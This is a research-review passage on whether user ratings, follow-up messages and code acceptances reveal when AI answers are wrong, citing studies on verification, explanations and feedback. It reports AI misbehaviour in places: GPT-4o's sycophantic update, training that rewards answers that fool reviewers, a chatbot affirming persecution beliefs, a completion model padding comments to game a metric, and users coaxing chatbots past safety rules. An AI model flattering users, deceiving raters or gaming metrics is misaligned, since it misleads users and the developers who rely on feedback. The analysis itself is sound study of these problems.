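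Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that checking is generally easier than producing. He noted that spectators who could never play professionally can see who is winning, shoppers can compare smartphones they couldn't build, and companies spend far less time assessing employees than the employees spend working. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, argued the same year that checking is much easier than doing in almost every field of research and development. For example, testing whether a graphics chip is good is much easier than building a good one.

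Leike estimates that writing a paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS takes over 1,000 hours, and that its four reviewers spend about 12 hours on it in total. Yet separate committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, which Leike calls incredibly high. But the conference rejects roughly three quarters of submissions, so two committees choosing at random at that rate would agree more than 60% of the time. Two committees could also agree and both be wrong.

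Leike gives some exceptions. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't tell what is in them without expensive lab equipment, and the market is often full of poor products. The sceptics expect a similar problem with AI answers in fields like law and medicine. Leike also says that checking is harder when something was built to deceive the checker, and he isn't sure that reviewing code is easier than writing it if the reviewer can't run it.

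### What makes a task easy to check

The AI researcher Jason Wei set out the idea more carefully in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025). He gives five properties that make a task easy to verify:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The result of the check closely matches the quality of the solution.
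5. The check can rank solutions by how good they are, as well as passing or failing them.

A finished sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, and anyone can see whether a website works. But checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as long as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

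Wei's "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. He expects AI to solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. This is a claim about training with automatic checks. On a task with all five properties, a developer can train on the check itself and doesn't need user ratings. Ratings are most useful on tasks that the user can check but a program can't. For example, a user may remember a decision that a meeting summary left out.

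Wei also points out that some preparation can make checking much easier. A maths answer is trivial to check with an answer key, and a program is quick to check with a good set of tests. This helps developers more than users, since a user who had the answer key wouldn't need to ask.

### When the checker doesn't know what to look for

John Wentworth thinks that checking usually isn't easy. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he uses his keyboard, carpet and refrigerator as examples. He expects that researching any of them in depth would usually reveal a flaw he would have paid to avoid. He didn't know to look for the flaw, so it didn't affect what he bought, and the manufacturer had no reason to fix it.

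In the discussion below the essay, Wentworth gives harder cases. Someone who outsources part of an app has to check whether a large chunk of code does the right thing and has no security holes. Software can prove such things mathematically, but specifying exactly what the code should do is at least as much work as writing it. In another case, 100 workers build a product that works only if all of them do their part correctly. If it fails, a worker still doesn't know whether their own part was at fault. This is a problem for the view that ratings become reliable once people see the outcome, because an outcome with many causes is weak evidence about any one of them.

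One commenter replied that learning more about popular products mostly turns up clever features rather than hidden flaws, and that a buyer only needs a purchase that improves their life. Another argued that a good code reviewer who can't follow something will ask for an explanation or a simpler version, so the only danger is code the reviewer wrongly believes they understand. This commenter thinks that mistake is rare, but it wasn't rare among the student programmers in Wen's experiment.

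A further reply, *this is not a good characterization of Paul's views*, accused Wentworth of moving from the claim that some properties are hard to check to the claim that most of the important ones are. Wentworth answered that he doesn't need the stronger claim, because if an AI system could kill everyone, a single essential property that nobody can verify is enough to make relying on the system unsafe.

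Ratings can be useful even when users can't check everything in an answer. If users can check nine of the ten things that matter, their ratings will favour a model that does better on those nine. But the ratings won't reward improvement on the tenth, and training may make it worse to improve the others. Checking may also get harder as training goes on, because rewarding work that looks good to a reviewer also rewards work that fools the reviewer, as a comment on the essay *A minimal viable product for alignment* points out.

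### What it costs to check five kinds of answer

These times are rough estimates, and they assume a user with no special training except in the case of the memo.

| Answer | Cheapest useful check | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| An arithmetic result | Repeat it in a spreadsheet (seconds) | Wrong numbers in the question |
| A program that fails | Run it (seconds to minutes) | Failures on inputs that nobody tried |
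| A cited fact | Open the source and find the passage (minutes) | Errors in the source |
| A legal memo | Look up each case it cites (an hour or more, for a lawyer) | Cases and arguments that the memo left out |
| A medical plan | Ask a doctor (days), or follow it and see | Harm that appears later, or recovery that would have happened anyway |

A program that fails every time is easy to catch. If a program fails on one input in 100, a user who tries five inputs has about a 5% chance of seeing a failure, and would have to try about 230 to have a 90% chance. Automatic tests make this easier, but Keles argues that they check only the facts that someone chose to state, and doubts that two people would write the same tests for the same system.

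Checking a legal memo involves two very different tasks. A lawyer can look up the cases it cites, much as anyone can open a link. But to find out whether it missed a decisive case, the lawyer has to redo the research, so a full check takes about as much work as writing the memo.

Waiting for the outcome may not make the medical plan much easier to judge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of patients recover on the right plan and 60% on the wrong one, and that patients approve of their plan if they recover and disapprove if they don't. They then disapprove of 40% of wrong plans and 20% of right ones, so the gap d − f is only 0.2, even though every patient saw the outcome.

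### Do explanations make errors easier to catch?

Chatbots usually explain their answers, and a good explanation could make checking much easier. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Justified or Just Convincing*. They define error verifiability as how well a model's explanation helps a rater judge whether its answer is correct.

Zhu and colleagues collect judgments of each answer with and without the explanation. They sort the answers into four groups by whether the answer was correct and whether the judgment without the explanation was right. The overall score is the unweighted average, across the four groups, of how often raters who see the explanation judge correctly. A rater who accepts every answer scores 0.5 however accurate the model is, because they are right about every correct answer and wrong about every incorrect one.

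The score can be expressed using the approval formula's d and f. The two wrong-answer cells average to a detection rate d, and the two correct-answer cells average to 1 − f. So the score equals (1 + d − f)/2, and d − f is twice the score minus one. The only difference from the formula's d and f is that these weight easy and hard answers equally, which real use wouldn't.

Zhu and colleagues asked 19 undergraduates who had passed a maths and reading test to judge answers to competition maths problems. Each student judged eight answers without explanations and eight with them. The students were right 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% with them. The difference is about four judgments out of 152 in each condition, so it could easily be chance, but there is no sign that explanations helped. The students could probably work out many of the problems themselves. Three small AI models,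 judging the same answers without reasoning first, went from 55.0% to 84.8% correct when given the explanations. So an explanation may help a weak rater a lot, and most people who ask a chatbot a question know less about the subject than those students did.

All the cell scores in the study come from these AI raters. Their agreement with the students was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Zhu and colleagues call this high, though most people would call it moderate. The scores below are for Tulu 3.1, a small open model, on school-level arithmetic problems. The first column shows its scores after training on example answers, and the second after preference training.

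| Share that raters judged correctly with the explanation | Before preference training | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers they accepted without it | 0.717 | 0.602 | 0.656 |
| Wrong answers they rejected without it | 0.872 | 0.824 | 0.830 |
| Correct answers they rejected without it | 0.872 | 0.889 | 0.897 |
| Correct answers they accepted without it | 0.955 | 0.977 | 0.974 |
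| Average of the four cells | 0.854 | 0.823 | 0.839 |
| Model's accuracy | 65.9% | 82.2% | 88.2% |

The fall from 0.717 to 0.602 matters most for ratings because it means that, after preference training, the explanations exposed fewer of the wrong answers that look right at first. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training made bad explanations more convincing, which would fit Wen's experiment. Another possible reason is that the remaining errors were harder to spot. The model's accuracy rose by 16 points between the two stages, and training probably removed the easiest errors to catch, so the fall could have happened even if the explanations hadn't changed. Wen's team avoided this problem by comparing only questions that the model got wrong both times. The fall also didn't appear on a test of general knowledge, where the same figure rose slightly, from 0.286 to 0.299.

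Users of the later model would still be better off. With the cells weighted equally, the wrong answers that got past the raters fell from about 7% of all answers to 5%, and then to 3% in the final model. But the ratings give the developer less information about the errors that remain.

Zhu and colleagues also compared seven models and found that more accurate models were not easier to check. On the arithmetic problems, Llama 3.1 8B was 78% accurate and scored 0.804 for ease of checking, while DeepSeek-V3 was 96% accurate and scored 0.569. In the approval formula, d − f drops from about 0.61 to 0.14. Each test had 200 questions, so the scores of the most accurate models depend on very few errors. Zhu and colleagues say the most accurate models tended to be among the hardest to check on all five tests, but Llama 4 Maverick was a clear exception on competition maths, where it was 90% accurate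 and had the highest score of all seven.

When two models are equally accurate, ratings will favour the one whose errors are harder to spot, because raters approve of more of its wrong answers.

### Do people check when they can?

An easy check raises the detection rate only if people do it. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to show mirror self-recognition. Each question appeared next to a chatbot's answer, and three of the six answers were wrong. Participants earned a small bonus for each question. They could ask the chatbot more, press a button that opened a Google search, or visit any other site. A browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

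Most people either always or never checked the web. Of these, 82 looked at web pages that weren't AI tools for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. Only 13% used no source at all, counting further questions to the chatbot as a source. The correctness of the chatbot's answer had no detectable effect on whether people checked it on the web. People who trusted chatbots checked much less, and people checked somewhat more when they thought the question was hard for a chatbot.

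Participants probably checked answers more often in this experiment than people do in ordinary use. They knew that the extension was recording them, and the search button was a constant reminder. Yazan and colleagues also excluded anyone who agreed with the chatbot on every question and finished in under five minutes. This was a sensible way to remove people who weren't trying, but it may also have removed people who would treat a chatbot the same way at home.

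Looking at more web pages didn't predict getting the answer right. Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which online sources conflict, and they picked the chatbot's wrong answers from the misleading ones that search results often gave, so someone who searched would often have found the same mistake. A search should help more on most factual questions. The experiment does show that a quick check can still be a poor one, which is the concern of Wei's fourth property.

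Tone also affected people's judgment. Half the participants got a chatbot that used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!", and their odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice those of the other participants. The chatbot's tone made no clear difference to how often people checked its answers.

People also have a good reason to check less as models improve. Suppose a check takes two minutes and catches every error. A user then spends ten minutes checking per error found if the model is 80% accurate, and more than three hours if it is 99% accurate. Unless the errors are very serious, a sensible user stops checking, so d falls even though each check still takes two minutes.

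### AI critics

Another AI can do part of the checking. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike says that people are bad at finding subtle bugs in a large program, but can much more easily judge whether a possible bug is real once a model points it out. In a 2022 essay, he reported that AI critiques had helped people find 50% more flaws than they found alone, using models far weaker than today's.

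Zhu and colleagues tried two newer versions of this idea. For maths, a critic model compared an answer with several other attempts at the same question and rewrote the explanation to point out where they disagreed. The verifiability score rose by 0.02 to 0.08 for all three models they tried. On competition maths with Llama 3.1, the critic raised d, the share of wrong answers that raters caught, by about 11 points, and f, the share of correct answers that they rejected, by about 3 points.

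The same method didn't reliably help with factual questions, where several attempts can repeat the same false claim. For these questions, Zhu and colleagues used a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to check each claim. Tulu 3.1 then rewrote the explanation with a note beside any claim that Claude had marked false or unverifiable. This raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09. Rewriting explanations in a clearer or less confident style gave no consistent improvement, so raters seem to need new information more than better presentation. However, the raters here were AI models, and the fact-checker was much more capable than the small models it checked, which isn't possible when checking the best model available.

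In Yazan's experiment with real people, participants who consulted more AI tools, such as another chatbot or an AI search summary, got more answers right. But when Yazan and colleagues separated the questions the chatbot got right from those it got wrong, the link was clear only for the ones it got right. A second AI seems to have reassured people about correct answers, which lowers f, without clearly helping them catch wrong ones. That could be because different chatbots make similar mistakes on questions like these.

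An experiment could settle how much more reliable ratings become when answers are easy to check. Researchers would estimate in advance how much effort each task takes to check, give people doing their own work a mixture of correct and incorrect answers, and record both their checks and their ratings, with and without an AI critic. If d − f were large on tasks that take seconds to check and shrank steadily as checking took more effort, the optimists' first premise would hold for the easily checked tasks. If d − f were small even on those tasks, the main obstacle would be people's habits, and making checks easier wouldn't improve the ratings much.

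## What reactions in ordinary chat reveal about errors

Yazan and colleagues paid people to judge answers and gave them a search button. In ordinary chat, nobody pays users to check answers, and most users don't rate the answers they get. Developers have to infer which answers were wrong from the few ratings they receive and from what users type next.

### How few people rate an answer

*UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations that users of a popular Chinese AI assistant had agreed to share. In a random sample of 400,000 dialogue turns, likes and dislikes were extremely rare compared with actions such as sharing an answer. A set of 40,000 conversations contained only 65 dislikes. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* cites a figure of 1–3% for the share of users who give thumbs feedback. It adds that people seldom click the links in an AI's answer, so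 developers can't rely on clicks for feedback as search engines do.

Hong and colleagues instead looked at what people did around the time they clicked dislike, and wrote rules to find the same behaviour elsewhere. A language model then checked the matches. The last column of the table below lists harmless explanations for the behaviour that the rules and the model might not rule out.

| Signal | Number in 40,000 conversations | What the rule looks for | What else could cause it |
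|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 10,337 | A message very similar to the last request | The user wants a second story or joke |
| Rephrase | 4,773 | The last request in other words | The user thought of a better question |
| Skim | 756 | A new message sent too soon to have read the answer | The first line was all the user needed |
| Complain | 199 | Wording that expresses dissatisfaction | The user disliked a correct answer |
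| Dismiss | 187 | Wording that brushes the answer off | The user lost interest |
| Dislike | 65 | A click on the dislike button | The answer was correct but too long |

Dislikes make up about 0.4% of these signals, and repeated or rephrased requests make up 93%. The rules detect far more dissatisfaction than the dislike button. But someone who believes a wrong answer has no reason to repeat the question or complain, so the extra signals probably miss many of the errors that the button misses.

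Developers can still compare two models when ratings are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users dislike 0.5% of wrong answers and 0.1% of correct ones. They would then dislike 0.12% of answers from the 95% accurate model in the approval example and 0.14% from the 90% accurate model. A developer would need about 510,000 answers from each model to detect the difference, and a large chatbot produces that many within a day.

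The same ratings are much weaker evidence about any particular answer. When 90% of answers are correct, a dislike raises the chance that an answer is wrong from 10% to about 36%, but the absence of a dislike lowers it only to 9.96%. So a developer can't assume that an unrated answer is correct, and nearly all answers are unrated.

### What people like and dislike

Hong and colleagues also sorted 1,000 answers that had drawn negative feedback by what was wrong with them. Claude Opus 4.7 named each answer's fault, and people checked the categories. The most common fault was being too long or repetitive, at 34.3%. Another 24.8% of the answers were incomplete, 11.5% misunderstood the request, 11.0% contained a factual error and 10.1% gave unreliable information.

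If these shares are typical, a developer who removed every factual error would eliminate about 11% of the negative feedback. Cutting the complaints about length by a third would eliminate about as much, and is surely easier. The shares are a rough guide, since Hong and colleagues picked clear examples for a benchmark, and many people use this assistant for small talk and role-play. Claude could also have missed errors, and nobody would see the errors in answers that users liked.

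Among 1,000 answers with positive feedback, the most common strength was accuracy, at 17.4%, followed by depth of knowledge. This is some evidence that positive ratings track correctness, but Claude assigned the accuracy label by reading the conversation, so the label covers answers that looked accurate to both the user and Claude.

Dislikes are also hard for other people to predict. Three people with customer-service experience each read 50 conversations, half with positive feedback and half with negative. They guessed the user's reaction correctly 66% to 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

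Users can even give worse conversations more thumbs-ups. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for Claude conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that don't fit their own values. Among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of this got thumbs-ups more often than the baseline. In some of them, the chatbot agreed that the user was being persecuted. If the same is true of wrong answers in general, d is below f. But severe cases are rare. The most common type, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations in the main sample. The study mostly measured the risk of harm, because a chat log rarely shows what someone came to believe. Sharma and colleagues also say that some people may want to defer to the AI.

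### The update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI trained its April 2025 update of GPT-4o partly on thumbs ratings, which was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But the updated model flattered users, and OpenAI concluded afterwards that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers and had probably amplified the flattery. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own.

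OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good before the release, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), a risk staff had discussed for some time. OpenAI also overruled expert testers who were uneasy about the model. They hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style.

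The release finished on Friday 25 April. OpenAI then watched early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday the model was clearly not behaving as it should. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. User feedback had helped cause the problem and may also have helped reveal it. OpenAI doesn't say whether the warning came from thumbs ratings or from people describing what was wrong, which would matter a lot for deciding which kind of feedback to trust.

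Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to test for sycophancy, offer an early trial to users who want to give feedback, and give hands-on testing more weight. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* it said it would change how it collects and uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily. That should help with errors that people discover later, but not with answers they can never judge.

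### Learning from what people type next

Users can explain what was wrong with an answer in a typed reply, but not with a thumbs-down. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied such replies in two public collections of conversations. People in the LMSYS collection were mostly testing chatbots, while those in WildChat got free access to GPT models for everyday tasks in exchange for sharing their logs.

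Liu and colleagues read 109 conversations and labelled each message after the first. Negative feedback included rewording a request, pointing out an error (with or without a correction) and asking for something missing. In the later turns of long conversations, more than half of the messages contained feedback, and praise was rare. Feedback is probably less common in general, because the LMSYS conversations came from a set that an earlier team had already labelled as containing feedback. The categories also cover much more than error reports. For example, "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" counts as negative feedback even if every point on the plot is correct.

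Praise was also hard to interpret. In LMSYS, many people praised a chatbot to encourage it to break its safety rules. In WildChat, the requests that led to praise were better written on average than others, so praise there may more often have gone to good answers to difficult requests.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether feedback could improve two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. In one version, they trained the models on the original answers, rewarding those that users praised and penalising those that users criticised. In the others, GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers for the small models to imitate, either to random requests or to requests where users had criticised the first answer. To replace the criticised answers, it wrote one set without seeing the user's complaint and another after reading it. The table gives the results for the WildChat data. MT-Bench has 80 short questions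 written by people, and WildBench has longer, more complex requests from real users. Higher scores are better on both.

| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Reward praised answers, penalise criticised ones | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
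| New answers to criticised requests, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers to criticised requests, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint helped both models on the short MT-Bench questions and hurt both on the complex WildBench ones. With the LMSYS data, it again lowered both models' WildBench scores, but it helped only Vicuna on MT-Bench. Liu and colleagues suggest that this training may help only with easier tasks. Alternatively, WildBench requests may already be clear, and a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

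Errors in identifying the feedback could also be part of the reason. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to find feedback in the large logs. On the conversations they had labelled by hand, it found only 36% of the feedback messages, and 39% of the messages it flagged weren't feedback.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, offer another explanation, that AI judges fail to notice the improvements. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 model to 500 difficult questions and had another model plant an error in each, in four ways. For example, it deleted the condition from a database command, which then erased every user instead of only the inactive ones. Two models then revised the answers, with or without a complaint that explained the fix. The team repeated this with 1,000 real complaints from chat logs, and an AI judge decided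 whether each revision fixed the problem.

| Result | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B (much smaller) |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors fixed without the complaint | 86.3% | 42.7% |
| Planted errors fixed with the complaint | 95.6% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints resolved without seeing them | 70% | 26% |
| Real complaints resolved after seeing them | 89% | 53% |
| Judge preferred the only fixed answer, planted errors | 54.6% | 80.9% |
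| Judge preferred the only fixed answer, real chats | 34% | 54% |

The last two rows cover cases where only the revision written with the complaint solved the problem. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint and often picked the faulty one or called a tie. It had almost always chosen correctly between o3's original answer and the version with the planted error, which differed in little else. So it probably missed the error in the revisions because they also differed in style. Users' complaints therefore contain information that a strong AI reviewer misses, which is good evidence for the optimists.

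In a test with planted errors, Gemini fixed 86.3% of them with no feedback, 89.7% when told only that its answer was wrong, and 95.6% with a full explanation. That minimal feedback, which is roughly what a thumbs-down provides, gave about a third of the benefit of a full explanation.

The real-chat results are weaker evidence about correctness than the planted-error results. The experimenters wrote both the planted errors and the complaints about them, so they knew the complaints were right. In the real chats, "resolved" means that the revision did what the user asked, and nobody established that the user was right. The judge's verdicts on these chats also agreed with a human annotator's only slightly better than chance. Only 47.9% of the real complaints applied to anyone asking the same question. The rest were personal, like asking for a vegan version of a pasta recipe.

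Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised answers but didn't train a model on the complaints. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, did, using a method that doesn't need a separate judge. After a user replies, the method puts the reply into the model's prompt and recalculates how likely the model would have been to write each token of its first answer. The training signal for a token is

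log(probability knowing the reply ÷ probability without it).

If the user's reply cuts a token's probability from 0.6 to 0.2, the signal is about −1.1, and training makes that token less likely. If someone asks for only yes or no and then objects to a full sentence, the method penalises the extra words but barely penalises the "yes".

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on about 14,000 WildChat conversations, which an earlier team had chosen because they contained feedback. Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on a test of which answers an AI judge prefers, from 83.9 to 85.0 on following instructions, and from 62.5 to 63.3 on a test of knowledge. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on the preference test but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on difficult maths and coding questions. When trained on randomly chosen conversations, Qwen3-8B also fell slightly on those questions, from 14.0 to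 13.4. The larger gains were in style and following instructions, which users can see for themselves.

The method relies on the model to interpret the user's reply. If a user wrongly insists that a correct answer is wrong, a model that treats the user as right will learn the mistake. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could reward misleading answers, and that the method can't by itself distinguish helpful replies from manipulative ones. When the user changes the subject, the signal is close to zero and sometimes slightly positive, so the method leaves unnoticed errors alone or mildly reinforces them. Users may even thank an assistant that failed, as *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) found with simulated customers.

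### Comparing preferences with correctness

One small study directly compared people's preferences with a correctness score. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) studied when an assistant should ask what an ambiguous question means. They used GPT-4o-mini to score each answer against a reference answer. To test the score, they had eight people who knew what the asker had meant compare 12 pairs of answers each.

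People called the two answers equally good in 39 of the 96 comparisons. In the other 57, they preferred the answer with the higher score 41 times, or 72%. If they had chosen at random, a result this good would occur less than once in 1,000 tries. That slightly overstates the certainty, because each person made several of the choices. If we split the ties evenly, the higher-scoring answer wins about 63% of all comparisons.

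The 95% confidence interval for the 72% runs from 59% to 82%, so the sample is too small to tell whether preferences follow the score closely or loosely. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus five points would take about 310 non-tied choices, or roughly 520 comparisons if ties stayed as common. The score would still be one model's estimate, and a tie could still mean that both answers were equally correct or that people missed a mistake in one.

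These raters also had an advantage over ordinary users because the experimenters had told them exactly what to look for, but they still missed errors. In another part of the study, people accepted ten answers that a simulated user had rejected, and six of those conflicted with the intended meaning of the question.

None of the studies of chat logs checked the answers that users left unmarked, so we can't estimate d or f from them. A chatbot company could estimate both by having specialists check a random sample of answers to factual questions, whether or not users reacted to them. It could then compare how often dislikes, complaints and repeated requests followed wrong answers and correct ones. If these reactions were several times as common after wrong answers, including subtly wrong ones, as after correct answers of the same length and tone, ordinary chat would contain a useful signal of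 correctness. If they were about equally common after both, developers would mostly be learning which answers people enjoy reading.

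## Do programmers accept AI code because it is correct and secure?

Programmers' approval of AI answers should track correctness better than chat users' approval does, because programmers can run what the AI wrote. Many also have automated tests, know the subject and have to keep working with the code. If their approval doesn't track correctness, approval of AI legal advice probably doesn't either.

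A programmer may accept code because it runs without an error message, because it does what they wanted on every input, or because it is secure, meaning that an attacker can't misuse it. Checking that the code runs takes seconds. Checking that it works on every input takes much longer, and the result is rarely certain. Running the program won't reveal most security holes, because they usually trigger no error and change nothing the programmer sees.

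### What an accepted suggestion means

Code editors show an AI suggestion as grey text at the cursor, and the programmer presses Tab to accept it. The best-known test of whether acceptance reflects usefulness is *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which used models that are now obsolete. The study gave 243 people, mostly computer-science students, 35 minutes to solve as many short programming tasks as they could. One group had no AI, and the others each used one model, either for autocomplete or in a chat window. Hidden tests checked whether each solution was correct.

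| Result | CodeLlama-7b | CodeLlama-34b | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in time per task (400 seconds without AI) | +10 seconds | −64 seconds | −78 seconds |
| Suggestions that programmers accepted | 9% | 5% | 15% |
| Chat answers that programmers copied from | 29% | 27% | 35% |
| Helpfulness rating out of 10 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 5.1 |

CodeLlama-34b seems to have saved people about a minute per task, yet they accepted its suggestions least often and rated it least helpful. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that programmers' preferences don't match their performance, but the evidence is weak. Each group had about 25 to 35 people, and neither CodeLlama-34b's time saving (p = 0.12) nor its lower acceptance rate than the 7b model's (p = 0.19) is statistically significant. The clearest result is that GPT-3.5 saved time, and programmers also accepted its suggestions most often, as we would expect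 if their preferences did match their performance.

Programmers may also have been right to reject much of what CodeLlama-34b suggested. Over half of the comments on its autocomplete complained that it lacked context, compared with about 30% for the other two models, and some of its suggestions were in the wrong programming language. Programmers accepted few of its suggestions, but when Mozannar and colleagues checked accepted code 15, 30 and 60 seconds later, code from CodeLlama-34b and GPT-3.5 was still there more often than code from the 7b model. The code programmers kept was a better guide to the time saved than the code they accepted.

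A developer learns even less from rejections than from acceptances. Programmers accepted only 11.3% of autocomplete suggestions. If half of the suggestions were correct, programmers accepted at most 23% of the correct ones, even if they never accepted a wrong one. The false-alarm rate f was then at least 77%, and the gap d − f was at most 0.23. People reject correct code because they have something else in mind or don't want to be interrupted. They were 3 to 10 times as likely to accept a suggestion they had asked for as one they hadn't.

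Acceptance also depends heavily on who is looking at the code. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, analysed 66,329 suggestions from a coding tool inside a large technology company. Programmers were more likely to accept a suggestion if they had often accepted suggestions before, if others on the project had, if suggestions came less often and if there was less code above the cursor. None of these features measures whether the code is correct. A small model built on such features correctly predicted 92% of decisions on a set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions. By the paper's figures, a large language model asked to make the prediction directly was right about 49% of the time, which is no better than chance.

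The two most useful predictors of acceptance were the programmer's past acceptance rate and the version of the code editor. Accepted suggestions tended to come from older versions. The company wouldn't reveal which AI model produced each suggestion, but it confirmed that newer editors tended to have newer models. So programmers may have accepted the newer models' code less often, or people who put off updates may accept more suggestions. A developer who compared models on these logs couldn't tell which explanation was right without assigning users to models at random.

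A programmer who accepts many AI suggestions could be writing routine code, which AI handles well, or could be failing to look closely. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested the second possibility with 55 students in an introductory programming course. The students' editor suggested one line at a time and was set up to sometimes suggest a wrong one, such as subtracting from a counter that should go up. Students who accepted more suggestions overall also accepted far more of the wrong lines (correlation 0.73). Their acceptance rate was almost unrelated to how many tests their finished program passed (−0.10).

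The first correlation is partly automatic, since anyone who accepts nearly everything will accept the wrong lines too. In the approval formula, such a student has a low d, so d − f is small even if they never reject correct code. The weak correlation with the final score suggests that many students fixed the wrong lines after running the program. If so, they judged the code fairly well, but only after the editor had recorded the acceptance.

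Careless users can still distort the data because they accept so much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two programmers each see 80 correct suggestions and 20 wrong ones. The careful one accepts 24 correct suggestions and one wrong one. The careless one accepts 80% of everything, or 64 correct suggestions and 16 wrong ones. The careless programmer then accounts for 80 of the 105 acceptances and 16 of the 17 accepted errors. Something like this probably happened in the students' data. The average student accepted about 18 suggestions, but the standard deviation was 31, so a few students must have accepted far more than the rest.

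### Training on acceptances

Cursor trains its autocomplete model, Tab, directly on what programmers accept and reject. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

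0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Showing a suggestion increases the model's expected reward only if the programmer has more than a 25% chance of accepting it. The reward Cursor actually uses also depends on the suggestion's size and whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has plenty of data. The model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying the two (0.79 × 1.28) gives 1.01, so the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, while programmers were interrupted less. This is an improvement, but a model could achieve it just by learning when to show nothing, without writing better code.

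This reward does not depend on whether the code works. A faulty suggestion that 30% of programmers accept gets a positive reward, while a correct one that only 20% accept gets a negative reward, and the model learns not to show it. The reward favours correct code only to the extent that programmers can recognise it in the second or two before they press a key.

According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally built its coding assistant, Copilot, to get the highest acceptance rate possible, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. Suppose programmers accept 60% of suggestions that add a closing bracket and 25% of suggestions that write a 200-character function. The bracket suggestions have the higher acceptance rate, but 100 of them give programmers 60 characters of code, while 100 function suggestions give them 5,000.

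GitHub now also counts the characters that programmers accept and then keep. Its updated model raised this figure by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. However, this measure rewards length, and an early version of the model learned to write longer suggestions by adding too many comments, the notes in a program that the computer ignores. Comments can't make a program fail, so programmers have little reason to delete them. GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

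Before testing a model on users, GitHub also inserts the model's suggestions into real projects and measures how often those projects still build and pass their tests. This limits the damage a misleading acceptance signal can do, at least for faults that the tests cover.

### Does code that programmers keep tend to be correct?

Programmers throw away much of the AI code they accept. Some accept a suggestion just to see it with proper colouring and formatting, then delete it. In *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, Davalos and Zhang (2026) reanalysed the RealHumanEval sessions, following each accepted passage to the end of the task. Programmers kept 13.7% of the autocomplete passages intact and discarded 62.2% completely. No passage copied from the chat window remained intact.

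Davalos and Zhang found nearly the opposite in a separate set of sessions where people wrote stories and essays with suggestions from GPT-3. The writers kept 92.8% of the characters that the AI had inserted, and deleted a smaller share of them than of the characters they typed themselves. A possible explanation is that code, unlike prose, fails when it's wrong. That would support the optimists on code and the sceptics on most other writing. But the writers were choosing among short suggestions, and one measure counts characters while the other counts whole passages. Davalos and Zhang say the difference could also come from the people or the kind of text.

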